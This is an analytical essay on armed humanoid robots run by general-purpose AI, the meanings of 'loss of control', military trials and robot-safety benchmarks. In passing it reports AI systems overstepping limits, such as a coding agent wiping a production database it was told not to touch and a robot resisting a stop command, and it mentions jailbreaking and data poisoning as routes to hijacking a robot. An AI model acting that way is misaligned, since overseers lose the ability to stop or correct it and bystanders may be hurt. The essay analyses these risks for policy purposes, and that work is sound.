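# Humanoid military robots, general-purpose AI and the risk of losing control

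## Humanoid robots, general-purpose AI and the meanings of losing control

Humanoid military robots have two legs, two arms and hands, and armed forces hope to send them into spaces made for people, such as stairwells, tunnels and the insides of ships. Developers increasingly drive them with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically built them for. An older military robot runs a fixed program or follows a joystick, whereas a robot with a general-purpose model can take an order in ordinary words and work out the steps itself. Armed humanoids are still in trials. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents for a story, which The Indian Express ran as *From dance floor to war*, and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit of the Chinese army. Whether humanoids driven by general-purpose AI would create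 risks of losing control once armies field them depends a good deal on what "losing control" means.

Suppose an infantry squad sends a humanoid robot with a rifle into a building, with a spoken order to clear the second floor. An operator in the street watches through the robot's cameras and has a stop button. The video link fails when the robot is halfway up the stairs, because of thick concrete or an enemy jammer. The robot still has its order and its rifle, and somebody is moving behind a door on the landing.

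The case is invented, but its setting is similar to what military researchers have modelled. In August 2025, researchers at a test centre of China's National University of Defense Technology described six "combat robots", split between two assault teams, clearing an enemy-held building room by room with troops. The researchers assumed equipment that might exist in five to ten years. The outcome on the landing would depend on the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement and how they handled civilians, none of which the study specified, according to Reuters.

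Mike LeBlanc, co-founder of the American maker Foundation Future Industries, argues in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that a humanoid could climb into a Humvee or stand behind a heavy machine gun because military vehicles, tools and weapons all fit a human body. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that hands and feet could in theory combine climbing with manipulation, but that wheeled, tracked or four-legged robots would generally be cheaper for simpler reconnaissance and supply work. The established alternative is the uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), a wheeled or tracked military robot with nobody on board. The six robots in the Chinese study could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, and a UGV can lose its video link just as easily. Legs and hands let a robot reach more places and objects, but much of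 the uncertainty about what it will do there comes from the model and the open-ended order.

Designers of autonomous machines traditionally had to anticipate the situations a machine would meet. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025), a policy note for a military AI commission set up by the Dutch government, explains how generative models could change this. They can turn spoken instructions into executable code, and they could carry knowledge from one setting into another. "Clear the second floor" would then be a usable command, but it does not specify many things, such as whether to clear a locked bathroom or what to do about a man who does not answer.

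### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is based on function, so it applies to weapons of any shape. In an account of United Nations talks on such weapons, A News reports that the person who activates one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. It also reports that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI.

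A humanoid robot is therefore not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The Chinese state arms company Norinco has shown a full-size humanoid called Fuxi, which an operator can steer remotely, according to RMF24's *Chiny tworzą armię humanoidalnych robotów. Bezpośredni udział na polu walki*. If the operator of such a machine also chose every target and fired every shot, it would be a remotely operated weapon. A wall-mounted turret, however, may well be an autonomous weapon if it fires at whatever its sensors match to a stored target profile.

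The Spider's Web essay *Robot-żołnierz nie musi nienawidzić. Wystarczy, że prawidłowo wykona rozkaz* (2026) points out that a rifle on a robot's back does not prove that its software is allowed to choose the target, and recommends looking at the operator's screen, the test conditions and the instructions for use. This matters to anyone judging these machines from a parade or a promotional film. If the software already contains the necessary functions, changing one setting could turn a remotely operated humanoid into an autonomous weapon without changing the robot's appearance.

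### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military autonomy usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. UNN's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat operations* reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, has suggested that humanoids might use weapons after a human has confirmed the target.

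With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. Some naval guns work this way against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the gun tracks and fires by itself because the crew has no time to approve each engagement, but they can break one off.

With a human out of the loop, nobody approves an attack or can call it off. Landmines are an old and simple example, and LeBlanc cites them in defence of his robots. Mines kill whoever touches them, friend or enemy, and he expects AI to make better decisions than a passive weapon. He is right that weapons without a human in the firing decision are nothing new. But a mine stays where soldiers laid it, and they can mark the field on a map. A humanoid can walk, open doors and pick things up, so where it may do harm is not fixed when it is switched on. Tests would have to establish whether it would make better decisions than a mine.

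Losing the video link can change which of these labels applies to the robot in the stairwell. If the robot needs approval for each shot, and its designers have made approval a hard condition, it cannot fire without the link. If it fires unless somebody objects, it can still fire, but nobody can object. It has then moved from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without anyone having decided that it should. One robot may also have a different arrangement for each function. It might climb stairs unsupervised, open doors under supervision and fire only on approval. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying which actions need approval and what happens when the connection drops.

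### Four events under one name

People use "loss of control" for at least four things that could happen to the robot in the building. These have different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

The plainest meaning of losing control is that the operator cannot intervene in time, even though the robot may be working exactly as its makers intended. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide to act, the command has to arrive, and the machine has to stop. If this takes longer than the time left before the harm, the person has no control over that harm. For example, a man steps onto the landing with his hands raised and is killed because the stop command reached the robot a second late or never reached it. A robot that loses its link, lowers its weapon and waits would not count, since that is the safe state its designers intended. Aviation has a close equivalent. *Degrees,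 Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that "loss of control" in aviation can describe a remote pilot being unable to command an uncrewed aircraft.

Even with a perfect video link, the AI itself may depart from its orders. Boulanin warns that a system might misinterpret a verbal command and deviate from the commander's intent, or develop subgoals that nobody wanted. In the building, the robot might chase someone off the second floor and across the roof into the next house, or treat "clear" as permission to shoot anyone who stays. This kind of failure is an action outside what the order allowed, given what the system had detected, with no broken part and no outsider to explain it. The condition about detection excludes many ordinary errors. If a robot classifies a broom as a rifle and then follows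 its rules for armed people, it has made a recognition error, however terrible the result. The definition also excludes cases where the machine does precisely what a bad order required. Spider's Web describes a program that correctly follows its instructions but processes outdated data and so leads people towards a catastrophe, without any rebellion.

Departures from orders range in seriousness from misreading an ambiguous phrase to resisting a stop command to finish the task. AI safety researchers worry most about the second.

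In the third kind of event, an enemy gains control of the robot. Stix and colleagues found that US defence documents use "loss of control" for, among other things, an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. Boulanin names data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and jailbreaking, in which an attacker words inputs to get around its safeguards. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares a compromised robot to an insider threat because it is already among the people it could harm. The paper covers robots in homes, streets and workplaces and expressly excludes states' use of AI-driven robots in war. Applying the comparison to an army is therefore an inference, though a short one, because a squad's own humanoid stands closer to the squad than any enemy weapon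 does. A takeover means that someone outside the chain of command can determine what the robot does. Jamming that only cuts the link stops the operator from intervening but is not a takeover, and what happens next depends on how the robot behaves on its own.

Finally, two sides' machines may react to each other faster than either government can make decisions. If the building were next to a ceasefire line, an automatic turret on the far side might fire at the humanoid, drones covering the humanoid might fire back, and a second battery might then fire at the drones. Every machine would be working as designed and every operator would have a good connection, yet within minutes there would be a battle that neither government had ordered. Boulanin classes this as a negative externality, meaning that the technology works as intended but harm arises at the level of the whole system. Faster operations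 also leave commanders less time to decide and make them rely more on machines. Ministers and senior commanders lose control in this case, and a stop button in the street would not restore it. If a government considers the incident, even hurriedly, and chooses to retaliate, that is escalation (a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict) but not this kind of loss of control.

Several of these events could happen in a single night. In Boulanin's example, which combines two of them, a weapon misreads its instructions, enters enemy territory it was supposed to stay out of, and so sets off an escalation. An investigator would still want to separate the misreading from the escalation, because better training of the model might have prevented the misreading, while a telephone line between the two headquarters might have prevented the escalation.

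### The term in AI safety and in weapons diplomacy

In the AI safety literature, "loss of control" usually means something much larger than an incident in one building. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report explicitly separates these scenarios from unintended behaviour in present-day systems, which it treats as a reliability problem. It argues that loss of control could happen only if AI systems had the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them, and people deployed the systems where they could do serious harm.

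By that standard, the robot on the stairs is not a case of loss of control, even if it shoots the wrong person and ignores the stop command, because soldiers can disable it and its battery will run down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reads the definition even more narrowly, as covering only catastrophic or existential risks. That reading is somewhat narrower than the wording of Bengio and colleagues, who say that the scenarios vary in severity.

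Other documents define loss of control differently. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that some current incidents would already qualify, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. A humanoid that continues to the third floor after being ordered to stop at the second would seem to qualify too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

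Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. They measure severity by economic damage and place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars. On that scale the building-clearing case is a deviation, even if everyone on the second floor dies, while a war that grew out of it could rank far higher. Economic damage is a poor measure of harm in a firefight, and Stix and colleagues concede that it may not be a perfect proxy. The literature behind the scale also has little to do with combat. Among 130 works they found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to plot, and only one of those ended in large-scale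 war.

The difference in meaning affects how to read experts' judgements of how likely loss of control is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and reported wide disagreement about future systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found such scenarios only weakly plausible but recommended continuing to monitor the capabilities that could enable them. Neither judgement settles whether an operator can stop a humanoid in a stairwell. For military robots, it is useful to define loss of control more modestly, as a state in which the people responsible for a system cannot direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent harm. This definition covers all four events, as long as one specifies who the responsible people are in each case.

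Diplomats speak of "human control" rather than its loss. In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, they disagree about how much human judgement and supervision the use of force requires. The treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to continue work on autonomous weapons for another two years. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot "meaningfully control", though the meaning of that phrase is disputed. This demand concerns how armies design and use a weapon, and it applies before anything has gone wrong.

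The two vocabularies overlap less than they seem to. An autonomous turret that hits exactly the kind of target its makers intended has not escaped their control, but it may still fail to meet the demand for human control because no person judged that particular attack. If an enemy hijacks an unarmed supply humanoid and walks it into a fuel store, its owners have lost control of it, but rules written only for autonomous weapon systems might not cover it because it was never one.

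## What armed forces and companies are testing in 2026

So far, humanoid robots in a war zone have mostly moved supplies. In February 2026 LeBlanc's company, Foundation Future Industries of San Francisco, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine, which it calls the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat zone. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which relays a report by the US broadcaster CNBC, says the US government supported the trial and Ukrainian officials took part. Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії*, citing the same report, adds that Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon did not comment. Almost everything public about the trial therefore comes from Foundation, which is looking for customers.

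### The Phantom in Ukraine

Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, told CNBC that the MK-1 had already proved its potential for moving cargo, which often puts soldiers at risk. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) also mentions reconnaissance and describes the logistics work as non-combat. Pathak gave Euronews Next a longer list of possible jobs, including mapping the inside of buildings and clearing them. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, a Turkish summary of that interview, reports that Foundation had tried some of these jobs in Ukraine.

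Accounts conflict on whether the trials in Ukraine included the use of weapons. *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) cites a BBC investigation from June which reported that they did, but Pathak told Euronews Next that tests of weapon use might begin next year. Both could be true if the robots in Ukraine held weapons without firing them. *March of the Machines*, a TIME feature (Campbell, 2026), describes a Phantom brandishing a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle at the company's headquarters. None of these accounts describes a Phantom taking part in a firefight.

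The trial showed that the MK-1 had weak protection against water and a short battery life. It can carry about 20 kilograms according to CNBC, or 25 to 30 according to Euronews. InternetUA reports that robots in the field needed stronger joints and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. The BBC's reporter found similar problems in San Francisco. According to Even Chen, the MK-1 on show there ran without an internal battery, could not get up after falling and had hands with limited grip. *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, Hiru News' repost of the BBC article, describes the 80-kilogram machine handling coloured children's blocks to produce training data. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of Campbell's feature in The Independent (Uganda), reports that Phantoms also fell to the floor more than once during TIME's visit. A robot like this, sent to clear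 a second floor, would be more likely to fall on the stairs than to pursue anyone.

Foundation says that its next model, the Phantom MK2, fixes much of this. The company claims that the robot can carry 91 kilograms, is protected from rain and dust, and has a control system that can learn a single task from as few as 60 human demonstrations. Pathak also claims that it survives impacts of about 100 g, against 12 to 15 g for the MK-1, and carries a 3-kilowatt-hour battery. The company is aiming for about six hours of operation, which would limit walking, lifting and computing to a combined average of 500 watts. Even Chen points out that the six hours and the ability to get up after a fall are company targets that nobody has verified.

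The MK2 is also late. According to TIME's feature, it was expected in April 2026, but InternetUA reported its presentation on 24 November, with early production planned for the beginning of 2027. In late October the company ran short of cash and paid its staff late, according to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which InternetUA cites.

### Contracts, talks and plans for armed robots

Foundation says it holds research contracts worth about 24 million dollars with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. These pay for trials in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. They do not cover buying tens of thousands of finished combat machines, according to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*. Foundation is also due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course, training Phantoms to place explosives on doors so that troops can breach a building more safely.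 LeBlanc now puts the company's US military contracts and funding at more than 70 million dollars, counting a firm it acquired, but he is the only source for that figure.

In November 2026 LeBlanc told the Financial Times that Foundation was in direct talks with the Israel Defense Forces' chief of staff about supplying up to 1,000 robots for the Hamas tunnels under Gaza. The robots would look for tripwires and neutralise booby traps, and the company is exploring combat missions for later. LeBlanc says he toured tunnels in Gaza with an MK-1. Israel has not confirmed the talks, its Defence Ministry declined to comment, and Even Chen found no report of a signed contract. IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* reports that the talks concern the MK-1, the model that could not get up after a fall. A large delivery for tunnel work therefore seems unlikely before the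 design changes.

Foundation's plans for armed robots have moved more slowly than it announced. In July Pathak told WIRED that the company would soon start giving its humanoids lethal capabilities and would probably unveil something within a couple of months. In late November InternetUA still described the company's defence work as focused on logistics, and said armed versions were possible if the US military asked for them.

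The US Army is interested in components as well as complete humanoids. In September it named five winners of xTechHumanoid, a competition that drew 103 proposals. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) lists two power systems, touch sensors for fingertips, a piece of software and only one complete humanoid. That robot, Alex, comes from the non-profit Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. It has 29 joints and ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control. Two of the five prizes went to power systems, which suggests that the Army considers energy a serious obstacle. The follow-on contracts are worth at most 1.25 million dollars, according to Reuters, a sum suited to exploratory work.

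### Who would decide to fire

Foundation's statements about human control of its armed robots are hard to reconcile. Pathak told NewsNation that AI would flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, while people made the final decision to use a weapon. The company also told TIME that it intended Phantom to engage only with a human "green light". But Pathak told CNBC that while most armed uses would keep some human confirmation, the robots would need to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical scenarios. (The Next Web reports the same remark with "some" armed uses in place of "most".) By November the company was again saying that it supported defence uses only if a human made the final decision on force.

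How much the exception matters depends on which situations count as time-critical. LeBlanc's argument for the robot is that it could open a door in place of a soldier who does not know whether a gunman is behind it. If there is a gunman, an operator has perhaps a second or two to see him, judge the situation and approve a shot. If that counts as time-critical, the exception covers one of the main jobs Foundation has in mind, and the robot would make hard decisions about whether to shoot without human approval.

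The usual case for military robots offers a decent reply to Pathak. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Reuters that a robot can be expendable if losing it saves a human life. A soldier at the door fires quickly because hesitation may kill him, but a robot can hold its fire, take the bullet and still show its operator who fired. The crew of a ship under missile attack can't wait in this way, so an automatic naval gun is easier to justify than an automatic humanoid. The argument weakens when soldiers stand directly behind the robot, or when a commander has only one robot and does not want to lose it.

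The promise that a human will make the final decision on force is open to interpretation. An officer who orders a robot to clear a floor has, in a loose sense, made that decision before the robot has encountered anyone. According to TIME, Pentagon protocols allow automated systems to engage only with human approval. Reuters describes the American requirement less strictly, as legal review, realistic testing and "appropriate judgment" by commanders and operators. The requirement as Reuters describes it would not clearly forbid Pathak's exception. He has also said that he sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and unmanned ground vehicles, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. In Ukraine, some armed drones already attack without a human in the loop when jamming cuts their link.

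Software that can attack without human approval at each step is further along than the humanoid body. In February 2026 the Californian company Scout AI ran a test with seven AI agents, programs that act on their own initiative. Its operators told the coordinating system where a blue enemy vehicle had last been seen. The system then sent ground and air vehicles, which found and attacked the target without further human intervention, according to a TIME article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda). This was the company's own test, and its robots had wheels or rotors, not humanoid bodies. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, who also sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure AI, thinks humanoids are "probably a couple years out" from combat.

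### What the Chinese army is looking for

The evidence from China is mainly documents, which show what military institutions want more clearly than what they have. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued a tender for one humanoid robot, with installation and technical training. Four months later, a notice for a humanoid "intelligent perception and dexterous operation system" listed a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, whose test centre modelled the six-robot building assault. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled either order.

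In June 2026 the PLA sought a system that would gather sensor data for humanoids from cameras, radar and motion recordings and label it, with some of the data covering terrain the robots could cross. The budget was about $300,000, roughly what Foundation reportedly charges the US military for a single robot. These purchases are on the scale of a research laboratory, although secret contracts would not appear in public notices. The data system may be the clearest sign among them that the PLA wants humanoids to move autonomously, because labelled terrain would be less useful to an army that only wanted to steer them by remote control.

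The university has also used student-style contests to try out roles. One event in a June 2025 competition simulated infiltration behind enemy lines, and robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. In another, they had to check identities and patrol at military bases. Norinco advertises Fuxi, its remotely operable humanoid, for jobs including sentry duty and patrol. These are much easier than an assault because the ground is familiar and there is usually no shooting.

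PLA Daily has been more ambitious, publishing an article in July 2025 that argued humanoids could move "from supporting combat toward primary combat", with a human verifying living targets before the robots fired. In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in China, the newspaper urged researchers to move new technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command released an AI-generated montage in December 2025 that showed humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming Taiwan's defences. The command wants an audience to imagine this, but the montage is not evidence of what any robot can do.

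Human verification would solve only part of the legal problem. The laws of war forbid attacks on wounded or surrendering fighters, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has cautioned that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognise surrender because it can depend on context, conduct and intent. A person might verify an armed man as a target, and the man might then drop his rifle before the robot fires. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control, but that leaves open whether the human or the robot has to notice the dropped rifle.

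Not all Chinese military writers are optimistic about humanoids. In a November 2025 commentary, Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, named unresolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. He expected humanoids to "stream onto the battlefield" only if engineers solved these problems and manufacturers cut costs and reached industrial scale. China is well placed to reach that scale, since its manufacturers accounted for about 95 per cent of global humanoid shipments in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures cited by Reuters. A factory that can build thousands of warehouse robots could quickly supply bodies for military ones, but only once engineers had solved the technical problems that keep them from fighting.

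### Whether armies need humanoids at all

Sceptics of humanoid robots can point to the drones and ground robots that already work in Ukraine. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to TIME's feature, and ground robots carry supplies and retrieve casualties. In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot. The humanoid trial in the same war involved two machines, each able to carry about as much as a full rucksack.

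Legs also create mechanical risks. A humanoid moves with some 20 motors, and a minor fault in any of them can make it useless. If it loses power, it may fall on somebody, whereas a UGV stays upright when it stops. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways. The drones that attack soldiers whenever they leave cover can also attack a humanoid, and Phantom moves at about 6.5 kilometres an hour, according to a social media post cited by 24 Канал.

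The Telegraph reported a price of about $150,000 per Phantom and Reuters about $300,000, so 1,000 of them would cost roughly $150 million to $300 million before maintenance. At that price, a commander may hesitate to treat them as expendable. Pathak told TIME that the unit cost would probably fall below $20,000 once production reached half a million. DonanımHaber, however, reports a target of the same price by the end of 2027, with output of at least 40,000 a year. Making half a million robots at 40,000 a year would take more than twelve years, so the two forecasts assume that the price will fall at very different production volumes.

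Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told CNBC that humanoids could have an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in certain scenarios involving stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors. LeBlanc also cites low bunkers that drones cannot reach. Foundation sees a role for humanoids between drones and soldiers and does not expect them to replace drones.

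This claim is much narrower and more believable than that of a robot army. Robot dogs can climb stairs too, so the humanoid's advantage is the combination of climbing and manipulation that Chou described. Nobody has published a trial comparing a humanoid with its cheaper rivals in the same building under the same conditions, so the advantage is still theoretical, as Bondar's wording allows. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Reuters that humanoids were not practical battlefield systems at present but "could very well be" in five to ten years, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

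Operators are most likely to lose the video link in the places where a humanoid body is most useful. An army that buys humanoids for these places will therefore want them to keep working without an operator, even if it bought them on the understanding that a person would approve every shot.

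## How a general-purpose model drives a robot, and why its behaviour is hard to test

A humanoid that works without an operator has to turn a spoken order into joint movements. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model for this, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Engineers train the model on recordings of many tasks instead of programming each job separately. They usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, and they expect the trained model to handle orders and objects that were not in the recordings.

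Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027*, a Croatian article on Foundation's Phantom, reports that humanoids use "world models", which use video, sensor data and simulations to predict how objects and people will behave. This gives little detail about how a Phantom would handle the order to clear the second floor. Google DeepMind and the humanoid maker Figure have described their civilian systems in more detail, and a military humanoid with similar software would probably process the order similarly.

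### From the order to the joints

A model large enough to interpret a sentence is too slow to keep a robot's hand steady, so developers often split the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) describes a system in which a planner with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) interprets the order and the camera images 7 to 9 times a second. A much smaller controller updates the movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's humanoid model has a similar two-part design, according to *GR00T N1* (2025). *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's 2026 version, which has a third layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

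The planner first has to interpret the wording of the order. In British English the second floor is two storeys above the street, and in American English it is one. A soldier would know which his sergeant meant, or would ask. A planner might choose the meaning that was more common in its training data and send the robot to the wrong floor. Boulanin, discussing robots that talk to civilians and enemy fighters, points out that speech recognition was too unreliable for anything beyond simple commands until large language models arrived, and that the technology still performs poorly in many languages. The robot on the landing could therefore fail to understand a resident shouting that there are children in the room.

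The planner also has to interpret what the cameras show. Older vision software picks out separate objects, whereas newer models can describe how objects and people relate to each other. Boulanin thinks this could help a weapon distinguish fighters from civilians and the wounded, but he warns that a system trained on culturally narrow data might misread ordinary behaviour as hostile. If the planner mistakes a man's crutch for a rifle, every later stage will act on that error.

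The robot then needs a plan. Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A plan can satisfy the wording of an order and miss its purpose. For example, the robot could clear the second floor by driving everyone who lives there down the stairs and into the squad's line of fire. The robot also has to recognise when it has finished. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that when the planner sorted video frames into five bands of task progress, it chose the correct band 57.4 per cent of the time. That was better than its competitors, and better than the roughly 20 per cent that guessing would score if the bands were equally common. But a robot that is wrong about its progress this often might report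 a floor clear with two rooms still unsearched.

In Helix, the planner passes its result to the controller as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Figure trained the two parts together, so the numbers came to mean whatever made the training succeed. Nobody can read them as a plan, so an investigator who recovered them after a shooting would not find a step such as "approach the door slowly". Google's planner calls the action model as a separate tool, which at least gives developers a point where they can record or block a step.

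When the planner is on the robot, a wrong interpretation of the scene is more dangerous than a slightly late one. The Helix controller makes 22 to 29 updates for each one from the planner. If a man drops his rifle, a new interpretation should still reach the controller about a seventh of a second later, and few soldiers react faster than that.

Finally, the robot has to stay upright. Figure's balance layer is a neural network trained entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Reviewing that much code would be hard, but an engineer could in principle find the instruction that made the robot step backwards, whereas the network contains no such instruction. Loose rubble or a rifle's recoil could push the robot in ways that its training did not cover, and if it stumbles, its rifle may end up pointing at someone other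 than its target.

Helix runs entirely on two graphics processors inside the robot, so it would keep working behind a thick concrete wall. Google offers its planner through an online interface and has a separate action model for robots without a connection. That smaller model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training and to control robots with many joints, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). A robot that depended on a remote planner would therefore have to use weaker software in the stairwell, where its operator could no longer help it.

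### What hands and legs add

Engineers can list nearly everything an ordinary armed UGV can do. It can drive, turn, point its sensors and fire its weapon. Its software may choose badly among these actions, but the list is short enough for testers to work through.

What a humanoid could do depends on what is in the building. It might open a door, turn on a gas tap, pick up a kitchen knife or use a dead soldier's rifle. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. With its hands full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. In other demonstrations, robots unscrewed a bottle cap and pushed exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. An earlier Figure robot, told to pick up "the desert item", chose a toy cactus. The same flexibility would help a soldier who needed "something to break the door", but the robot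 might choose a fire extinguisher or a gas cylinder.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the company's most advanced action model can complete tasks it was not trained on. This ability is a large part of what a buyer pays for, but it also means that neither the buyer nor the maker can list the robot's possible actions in advance.

A UGV cannot shoot once its gun is removed, but an unarmed humanoid sent into a building full of abandoned rifles might be able to pick one up and fire it. This is an inference from kitchen demonstrations, and clearing a jammed rifle is harder than closing a drawer. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that DeepMind's own figures show robots are slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. For the next few years, doors, taps and switches are probably a more realistic concern than captured weapons. A tracked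 robot with a good arm could also operate many of these fixtures, wherever it did not have to climb.

### Tests of physical safety judgement

Researchers have begun to measure whether the models that drive robots recognise physical danger. The published tests mostly use household, office and laboratory scenes.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built from American hospital injury reports and the physical limits of robots. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a constraint such as a maximum weight the robot may lift. Human raters supplied the correct answers. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. When they had to judge how a proposed action would change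 the risk, the best scored 74 per cent. They also did worse on video, where GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 per cent. In the image test, models had to point to objects the robot could safely handle, and they broke the stated constraint in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

The high score on written scenarios is the least relevant of these results, because a robot on a landing gets video and has to act. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for a robot that must carry its own computer. But the models they tested are more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that Google's newer planner outperforms its predecessor and other leading models in following safety instructions and detecting people. It stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. This works well in a warehouse, but a robot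 sent to search a building for people would stop at the first occupied room, so an army would have to relax the rule and repeat the tests.

Newer models still cause harm when they control a robot directly. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control of a robot arm in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in between; in another, a cat jumped into the laundry basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. They counted potential as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand was a failure even if nothing fell. Harm rates ranged from 9 to 77 per cent. Some models also became overly cautious around people with the physical robot, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes, so simulations can mislead about a model's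 caution as well as its danger.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, focused on orders that sound harmless but are dangerous in a particular scene. For example, they told a model to turn on a switch that powered a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Across three models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort, these tasks ended unsafely 71 to 100 per cent of the time. No model refused or asked for confirmation. On a physical arm, GPT-6 Astra wiped a bare computer memory module with a visibly wet tissue. The percentages are rough because the benchmark has only 36 tasks, some of which test deliberate misuse and manipulation instead. A squad should worry about a similar failure, because a robot ordered to "clear the second floor" might go ahead without accounting for a family in the back bedroom.

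The two studies that varied reasoning effort differ on whether more reasoning makes a model safer. Jindal and colleagues found that models kept to constraints better when they had more computing time to reason. Sun and Zhang found that GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe result in 71 per cent of the harmless-sounding cases at low effort and 94 per cent at high effort. This may be because the first study asked models to judge a picture, while the second asked them to complete a job. Longer reasoning can make a model better at both spotting hazards and finishing a hazardous task, and only tests in which the robot acts will show which effect is stronger.

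These tests show that a model can describe a danger correctly in writing and then fail to avoid it when it controls a machine. They do not establish how often an armed humanoid would shoot the wrong person, because they involved no weapons or enemies, and in the two that let models act, the robot was an arm. Google DeepMind evaluated its on-device model mainly on tasks for standing two-armed robots, and says that risks from mobile platforms and whole-body control are outside the model's current scope.

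### How many trials would be enough

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose that clearing the floor takes 200 steps and that the robot gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one mission in five would contain at least one failure. To complete 999 missions out of 1,000 without a failure, the robot would have to fail at no more than about one step in 200,000.

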